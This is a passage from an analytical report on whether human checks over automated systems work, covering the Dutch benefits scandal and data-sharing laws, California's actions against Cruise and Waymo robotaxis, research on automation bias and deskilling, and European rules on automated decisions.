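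The model helped select which parents came under suspicion, and its use of nationality made the selection discriminatory. The recovery rule determined how much money any parent under suspicion could lose, so parents whom the fraud team chose by hand suffered in much the same way as those whom the software chose. If the rule had been proportionate and caseworkers had been willing to accept explanations, many bad risk scores would have led only to some paperwork and perhaps a small repayment. Caseworkers therefore needed permission to be lenient more than another chance to review the file.

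### The resignation and the cost of putting things right

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament for passing the harsh rules, and judges for upholding them. Prime minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party won, and he remained prime minister until 2024.

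The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for how it had used nationality. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. One part of the state was paying another, so the fines were probably more useful as a public finding of fault than as a financial incentive.

The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and those who lost more can claim additional damages. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget for the whole operation at close to €12 billion, with thousands of objections still waiting for a decision. Palmen, whose warning the tax authority ignored in 2017, is now the junior minister in charge.

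Palmen hopes to finish by the end of 2027. Officials have completed nearly all the full assessments of what happened to each parent, according to the government's latest progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work concerns additional damages, which parents can claim through a government service or through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien.

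SGH has become a bottleneck. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the 2027 target. At 300 a month, the same claims would take until about mid-2029. Palmen has set up a task force to speed up the work. Moinat's question to the government, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cites a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claims.

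The legal position is also still changing. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify the steps, deadlines and support available to parents. In November the Hague District Court published a ruling that the state is liable for harm suffered by a victim's children. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). If higher courts agree with it, the state's final costs could rise again.

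A court or minister can stop a bad rule in a day, but somebody has to examine each family's losses individually. The Netherlands has been reviewing these losses for more than five years and still doesn't have enough people to do it quickly.

### New rules, a register and a supervisor

The most direct reform gave officials back some discretion. Parliament changed the benefits law in 2020 so that the tax authority could reduce disproportionate repayments and make exceptions for hardship. In 2022 the Council of State began to examine more closely whether government decisions were proportionate. A caseworker who notices that €200 is missing no longer has to demand €11,000 back, and a parent who still faces such a demand has a better chance in court.

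The government also tried to make its use of software more visible. In December 2022 it opened a public algorithm register, where agencies can describe the systems they use and what people do with the results. Publication was voluntary at first, and many agencies were slow to take part. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, some of them minor tools or experiments, and found only about 5% of them in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

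The Data Protection Authority set up a department in 2023 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The department brings regulators together, studies risks and publishes regular reports, but agencies do not need its approval before using a new system.

The rules on human review also became somewhat stricter. The GDPR generally prohibits letting a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect people, although national law can allow exceptions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow, so having somebody sign the final letter may not be enough for an agency to avoid the prohibition.

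These changes came too late to prevent another case. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile until 2023, three years after the SyRI judgment, to help choose students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents. The profile gave higher scores to students in vocational education and to those who lived near their parents, so it disproportionately selected students with an immigrant background. DUO's staff made the final selection and investigators visited students' homes, but this human review did not correct the bias. In 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

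A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. The inquiry found failures by parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again. It was right to look well beyond software, because a register of algorithms would not have revealed that judges were upholding an unnecessarily harsh reading of the law.

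### The law that critics called "Super SyRI"

Four months after the inquiry reported, the Senate approved the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS, its Dutch initials). The law has been in force since 1 March 2025 and lets public bodies and some private companies combine and analyse data about people. Privacy First's *SyRI coalition to Senate* records that the groups that had defeated SyRI called the law "Super SyRI".

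The comparison with SyRI is only partly fair. The law covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, financial crime, unexplained wealth, and complicated cases involving care and safety, such as domestic violence (Government of the Netherlands, *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). SyRI was mainly a tool against benefit and tax fraud. The new law also responds to several of the court's criticisms (Staatsblad, *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2024).

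| | SyRI | WGS |
|---|---|---|
| Human check | Analysts removed false alarms, but their method was not public | A person must assess whether the result was produced carefully before anyone outside the analysis receives it |
| Risk indicators | Secret | The partnership must explain its indicators or reasoning to the public |
| Algorithms | The law left room for self-learning systems | Nobody may use an algorithm whose results people can't trace and check |
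| Legal review | An advisory group of interested agencies | A committee set up by the partners assesses new kinds of processing |
| Audits | No regular independent audit in the SyRI rules | Regular privacy audits, with copies to the Data Protection Authority |
| Storage | Up to two years | Generally up to five years |

A person must check the result before the partnership shares it, but the law requires that reviewer to assess whether the partnership produced the result carefully, which isn't quite the same as whether the suspicion is correct. A partnership could follow every step of its method and still give the police a misleading picture of an innocent person.

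The Hague court wanted independent review before agencies combined their data, and the new committee only partly provides it. The partners set up the committee themselves, and its main power is to propose solutions when it finds a legal problem. The Council of State, which advises on legislation as well as hearing appeals, suggested reconsidering the committee's composition to make it more independent and authoritative, according to Staatscourant (2024).

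Critics had more fundamental objections. The SyRI coalition warned senators in a letter, *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden (35447)* (2024), that partners could share unproven suspicions and then act together against someone without a criminal court ever considering the evidence. One agency might refuse a permit while another starts a tax investigation. The coalition argued that this continued the thinking that had produced the childcare scandal. The Data Protection Authority had also urged the Senate to reject the bill, and its chairman said the bill left the door open for "unlimited surveillance", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA urges Senate to reject Data Processing by Partnerships Act*.

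The government argued that the partnerships already existed and needed clearer rules. Without such rules, it said, agencies might share too much, or fail to share information that would have protected a victim of domestic violence. The bill also changed considerably during its long passage through parliament. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* reports that the Council of State considered its main concerns largely met after the later amendments.

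The two sides even disagree about whether people will find out that a partnership is using their data. The coalition told senators that people would not find out, and that a single partner could block a request to see the information. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reports that people will be notified, with exceptions, and that the minister assured senators the exceptions would not become the norm. A duty to notify people is an improvement on SyRI, but its value depends on how often police and fraud investigators use the exceptions, and they will often have a plausible reason to.

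The law could also come to cover other areas. As passed, it allowed the government to add partnerships by decree, including ones against large-scale misuse of public money, which could again include benefit fraud. A separate act a week later, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), gave parliament a larger role in adding them. According to the explanation of that change in Staatscourant (2023), the minister can still allow a new partnership to start processing data before parliament acts in urgent situations. The coalition fears that parliament would then find it hard to stop processing that agencies already relied on.

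This is a more worrying sign of dependence than anything in the SyRI case. Agencies had run the four partnerships for years before the law covered them, and by 2024 the political argument was mostly about which safeguards to add, with little prospect of closing the partnerships. The WGS shows how little the 2020 judgment restricted data linking in general. It is not clearly a relapse, because it has a different purpose from SyRI and stronger safeguards on paper.

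During the Senate debate, the justice minister promised to test after one year whether the partnerships were following the main safeguards, and to review the whole law after five. The first test was therefore due in 2026. A useful test would count how many automated results the reviewers rejected and how often partners refused to tell people about the use of their data.

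## Have regulators put people back in charge of driverless cars?

Companies that run driverless taxis have competitors, unlike the Australian and Dutch benefits agencies. A company that pays someone to sit in every car will struggle to match the fares of one that doesn't. These cars also depend on modern machine learning, so they resemble the systems in the displacement argument more closely than MCAS or a trading algorithm does. In California, where much of the industry developed, the regulator has used two remedies when the cars behaved dangerously. In 2023 it took away one company's right to operate without a human driver. In November 2026 it let another company's cars keep driving themselves, but not on freeways.

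### A permit for each stage

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for three stages of development.

| Permit | Who sits in the driver's seat | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained safety driver who can take over | Test on any public road in the state |
| Driverless testing | Nobody, though remote staff stay in contact with the car | Test under the conditions the car was designed for |
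| Deployment | Nobody, if the service is driverless | Offer a commercial service to the public |

Most companies are still at the first stage, testing with a driver. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 with a permit for this and six that have received one for driverless testing. In September 2021 the California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission.

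In Baum and Laux's terms, the permits are gates and a safety driver is only a switch. Because the permits are separate, the DMV can require a safety driver again without banning the company.

In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A rounding error had shut down its driving system, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew the company's permission to test, and by late 2022 Pony.ai could test there again, but only with a safety driver. A driver would have had very little time to prevent the 2021 crash, so the requirement was probably more useful against slower failures.

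### The Cruise collision

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no formal power to impose anything milder, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

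A human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact. The car's second movement was much worse, because most people who had just run somebody over would get out and look before moving the car again.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the order, Cruise showed officials video only up to the car's first stop and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise at first said it had shared everything. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the national road safety regulator, and agreed to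 pay a $500,000 fine.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers and could have returned to the same streets with them the next day, but it soon stopped its driverless service across the country.

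Cruise brought cars with human drivers back to the San Francisco area in 2024, but it never regained its driverless permits. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise's technology now contributes to GM's driver-assistance system for ordinary cars.

The suspension did put human drivers back in charge in a competitive industry, and it was easy to carry out because plenty of people still knew how to drive. But it applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so San Francisco still had driverless taxis, and Cruise fell further behind while it had to use drivers. The suspension can't fully explain why Cruise closed, since the business was already losing heavily, but GM's reference to competition fits the displacement argument well. The DMV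 could require human drivers, but a taxi service that used them wasn't worth running for a company that had planned to do without them.

### Powers short of a suspension

The DMV no longer has to choose between a suspension and a polite request. New rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let it impose limits on a company whose permits otherwise remain in force. It can order a company to:

- run fewer cars
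- avoid certain areas, types of road or weather
- operate for fewer hours
- put a test driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions

Only the last of these gives someone in the car a chance to correct the software's mistakes. The others reduce the harm a mistake could do, but the software still makes every driving decision on the roads where the cars are allowed. People regain control over where and when the cars operate, much as they regained control over the design of trading halts.

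The rules also give more authority to people outside the company. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give the crews access to a manual override. Police officers can report a car's traffic violations to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV.

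Firefighters and police officers could always wave a human driver out of the way, and these powers partly replace that ability for cars without a driver. Activists had already found a cruder method in 2023, when they immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It updated the software and resumed the rides in late July.

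The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

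On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. In a statement quoted in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The order became public on 17 November.

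Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California's order doesn't apply there. Rides on city streets continued, and Waymo gives more than half a million of them a week. Passengers who would have used a freeway may have longer trips.

Waymo described the incidents as largely isolated and stressed that the closures on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. The company's own recall documents make "isolated" hard to accept. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Eleven incidents is a small number for a service of Waymo's size, but they repeated a fault that Waymo thought it had fixed in July. Every car also runs the same software, which may be why three of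 them made the same mistake at Burlingame.

The latest freeway recall covers all 4,488 cars in the fleet. By 30 November, Waymo still had no permanent fix and had instead stopped the cars from using freeways. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, a fault Waymo had already corrected with a software update. This fault is worrying for a similar reason to the one on Interstate 280. An officer directing traffic is a human check that works on ordinary drivers, and the software sometimes failed to respond to it.

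The order restricts where driverless cars may go but does not require Waymo to put drivers back in its taxis. Waymo can still run cars on California freeways with a person supervising, and Potter reports that it continues to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company has chosen to withdraw its freeway rides rather than hire drivers for them.

The freeway ban is a stronger check than the pause in May because Waymo can't end it alone. It must first convince the DMV that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed for. The DMV has given no date for a decision. Elsewhere, the timing seems to be mostly up to Waymo, so driverless cars could return to Phoenix freeways before California ones.

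### What would it cost to require drivers?

Waymo's best argument against wider restrictions is its safety record. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had roughly 1,026 over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185:

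841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026

1,026 − 841 = 185

On these figures, replacing the driverless cars with ordinary taxis would cause about three more injury crashes for every million miles driven.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, also found a large advantage for Waymo, though a smaller one. The study covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

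These comparisons measure the effect of going back to human driving. Neither study tested cars with a safety driver, who would leave the software in control most of the time and step in when it failed. A safety driver might prevent some crashes, such as one in a construction zone, but might cause others by taking over unnecessarily. Wages are a more certain cost. If they led to higher fares or a smaller fleet, and passengers went back to ordinary taxis and their own cars, more of them would be in crashes, even if the supervised Waymo cars were as safe as before.

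The 82% figure is much less useful for judging the freeway ban. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for less than a year by June 2026, and had paused them in May, so most of the miles were probably on city streets. The eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn would not have counted against the company either, because nobody crashed. Road workers on foot could easily die the first time a car enters a closure at the wrong moment, so the DMV was right not to wait for crash data.

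Limiting only one type of road also keeps most of the safety benefit that Waymo claims. The city service can continue without human drivers, while the DMV keeps the cars away from the places where they have repeatedly failed. If Waymo can't fix the problem, the DMV could allow freeway rides with a safety driver on board, which would cost the company money but let it keep using the software.

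## Does a required human check work?

A safety driver in a robotaxi has to notice when the software is wrong and act before it does harm. Australian compliance officers and Dutch fraud analysts had slower versions of the same job. Laws that require human checks assume people can do this job, and researchers have tested that assumption in medicine, banking, the courts and child protection, with very mixed results.

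### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

In 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors who received the original advice scored 84.9%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

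Every doctor in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so part of the 28-point gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

In a small study of breast screening, the same ten specialists read scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's help. They seem to have looked less carefully where the AI had flagged nothing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as early evidence because the researchers deliberately chose scans on which the AI often failed.

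People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in only 9.7%. Even if they found the right answer every time they rejected bad advice, they would have done better overall by always obeying the AI:

20.8 − 9.7 = 11.1 percentage points

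Bias can remain after a human check even when people don't follow the AI's advice closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers explained the difference, but the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They chose the applicant the AI strongly preferred only about 55% of the time, yet the generic AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians.

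The best evidence for human judgment comes from a US child protection agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which the teams could see an algorithm's risk score for some families but not for others. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from the home. Children in families whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of families in both groups.

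The social workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the 21% figure because there was no group of families whose cases the algorithm decided alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical.

This is probably partly because the social workers had information the algorithm lacked. It used past welfare records, while they could also read the new allegation and discuss what had changed in the family. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output and the data behind it has much less to add.

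Some professionals hardly respond to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a field trial with 1,891 cases in which giving judges a risk score had no measurable effect. The review found no sign that judges relied too much on such tools, which is reassuring about automation bias but doesn't show that judges can tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one.

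### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human check instead of fixing the algorithm or giving it up.

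Robodebt fits this argument. The minister added a manual step in 2017, but the unlawful calculation stayed in place while the scheme grew.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

People in the child protection trial used an algorithm well, which is evidence that the first flaw is not universal. But the trial supports Green's remedy, because the agency let researchers measure what happened when its staff used the tool. Few of the checks that governments rely on have been tested in a similar way.

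### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system or the company behind it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that a faulty system can then stay in use because everyone blames the operator.

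In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine, which was too late to react. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds earlier, but that the software had not recognised her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

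The driver was partly to blame, since investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. But Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, leaving the driver alone to monitor a machine that worked nearly all the time. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and Uber could have known that. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning about the job itself. If a company can expect almost anyone to fail at a task eventually, punishing the person who does won't make the next one much more attentive.

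### Can better design rescue the human check?

Many researchers accept these problems and reply that organisations can design human checks better. Their proposals have different amounts of evidence behind them.

**Interfaces.** *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which having the AI explain its advice reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. Making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's has reduced automation bias in simple tasks, but three designs of this general kind failed when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

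Giving overseers time and authority has less experimental support than the other improvements, but those improvements can't do much without it. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system and that overriding it never harm their careers, even if it slows them down. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Dutch caseworkers similarly believed that the law required them to demand a family's whole benefit back.

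**Training.** A course didn't make the doctors in Pakistan immune to wrong AI advice, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Experience in the task itself looks more promising. In a breast-imaging simulation, wrong AI estimates reduced the share of correct decisions trainee radiologists made about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%, but the more advanced trainees' performance held steady (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets were about as averse to algorithms as the public, so greater suspicion of machines doesn't explain the difference, but they may have differed from the public in ways other than training.

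The most useful training probably includes cases where the machine is wrong, as the simulator sessions for 737 MAX pilots now do.

Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this to be a reliable safety measure. A rate near zero is a good reason to suspect rubber-stamping. A high rate is harder to interpret because it may reflect mistakes rather than independent judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a 30.5% override rate, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Auditors therefore need to know which overrides were right. One way to find out is to plant known errors among real cases, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners.

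### Do people lose the skill to check?

Lack of practice may also weaken oversight over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI makes this worse because people hand over more of the work. There is still little direct evidence, and the two main studies have conflicting findings.

Both concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In Poland, researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of such growth, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience.

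Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so doctors should have found slightly more adenomas rather than fewer.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after it was taken away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but their results without it were about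 the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two findings may be compatible. The Norwegian trial counted only growths of 5 millimetres or more, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Doctors who have used AI might therefore miss more small growths but still find most of the important ones. Neither study lasted long enough to show the effects of using AI for ten years.

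Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In a 2016 study of 126 pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann did find a loss of manual skill. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings and so practise less, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots.

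Recognising a failed instrument is much like what a human overseer has to do. Casner's results suggest that this ability may fade sooner than the physical skill, which is worrying for jobs that consist entirely of judgment. Regular practice without the machine is the obvious remedy, but it takes time and loses some of the benefit of automation.

### Real review and rubber stamps in law

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The ban has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

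Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which Spain's data protection authority also published (AEPD (2025)), lists several beliefs as mistaken, including that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system and that human operators have the authority to decide.

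In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency disclosed only the general method. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

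The court rejected this argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal, so the bank was relying heavily on SCHUFA's score. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, applicants might not get an explanation of their score, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't be required to.

After this ruling, the test is how people actually use a score, whatever their job descriptions allow. A bank whose staff could reject SCHUFA's score but almost never did would have a weak defence, and its override records would be evidence against it. The court didn't set a percentage, so it is still unclear how much reliance is too much.

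In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that EU laws keep adding people to automated processes without establishing what those people can achieve, and that the AI Act expects almost superhuman abilities of them. They would start by defining the different kinds of human involvement more clearly. That would help, but it wouldn't show that people can do the oversight the law requires.

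### Loosening the rules in the UK and the EU

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main change, in effect since February 2026, allows organisations to let software alone make most significant decisions about people, as long as they tell those affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which is close to the European guidance, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

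In Baum and Laux's terms, the UK has replaced a gate with a switch for many decisions. The old rule often required a person to take part before a decision took effect, while the new one relies on the affected person to notice a mistake and complain. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many people didn't respond even when the government was about to send them a bill.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If a reviewer only rubber-stamps decisions, little is lost by removing them, and the organisation can spend the money on proper reviews for people who ask for them. But the case depends on organisations spending the money that way, and the Act doesn't require them to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

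In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22, which would let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. On the same day it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the requirement for human oversight. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal would have delayed them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission presented both proposals as simplification to help European companies compete, which is the kind of pressure the displacement argument predicts.

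### A test for a working check

Four questions can help distinguish effective control from nominal control. If the answer to any of them is no, the control is probably nominal.

1. **Can the person see the problem?** They need the skill to recognise an error and some information besides the machine's answer. An organisation can find out by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.
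2. **Can they decide in time?** The test has to use a normal workload. Citigroup's trader recognised the mistaken order after about 11 minutes, when the algorithm was already selling.
3. **Can they overrule the system?** The power has to cover the actual result. An aged care assessor in Australia can change the answers that go into the software but not the funding that comes out.
4. **Can they do so without penalty?** If managers blame a reviewer for a wrong override but never for a wrong approval, the safest choice for the reviewer is always to approve.

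## What had to be in place for regulators to succeed?

Before a human check can pass those four tests, somebody has to make the operator provide one. Regulators, courts and parliaments have managed this in some cases and failed in others. Six conditions might explain the difference:

- People can see the harm and trace it to the system.
- An authority has a permit, court order or other legal power to stop the system.
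- One rule binds all competitors at once.
- A fallback exists.
- Experts who don't depend on the operator can examine the system.
- People affected by the system can complain or sue.

The table compares eleven attempts and measures time from the first serious warning, though which warning that was is sometimes debatable. For the 737 MAX, the starting point is the Lion Air crash, because there is no evidence that anyone told the FAA about Boeing's worrying 2012 simulator session.

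| Case | Harm | Warning to intervention | Who acted, and with what power | Fallback | Check restored | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses | Flash crash | 5 weeks | SEC, by approving common exchange rules | Trading can wait | Time to react during an automatic halt | Yes, since 2010 |
| Naked access | Mainly a feared fault | 10 months from proposal to rule | SEC, by regulation | Brokers' own filters | Limits that people set and software applies | Yes, since 2011 |
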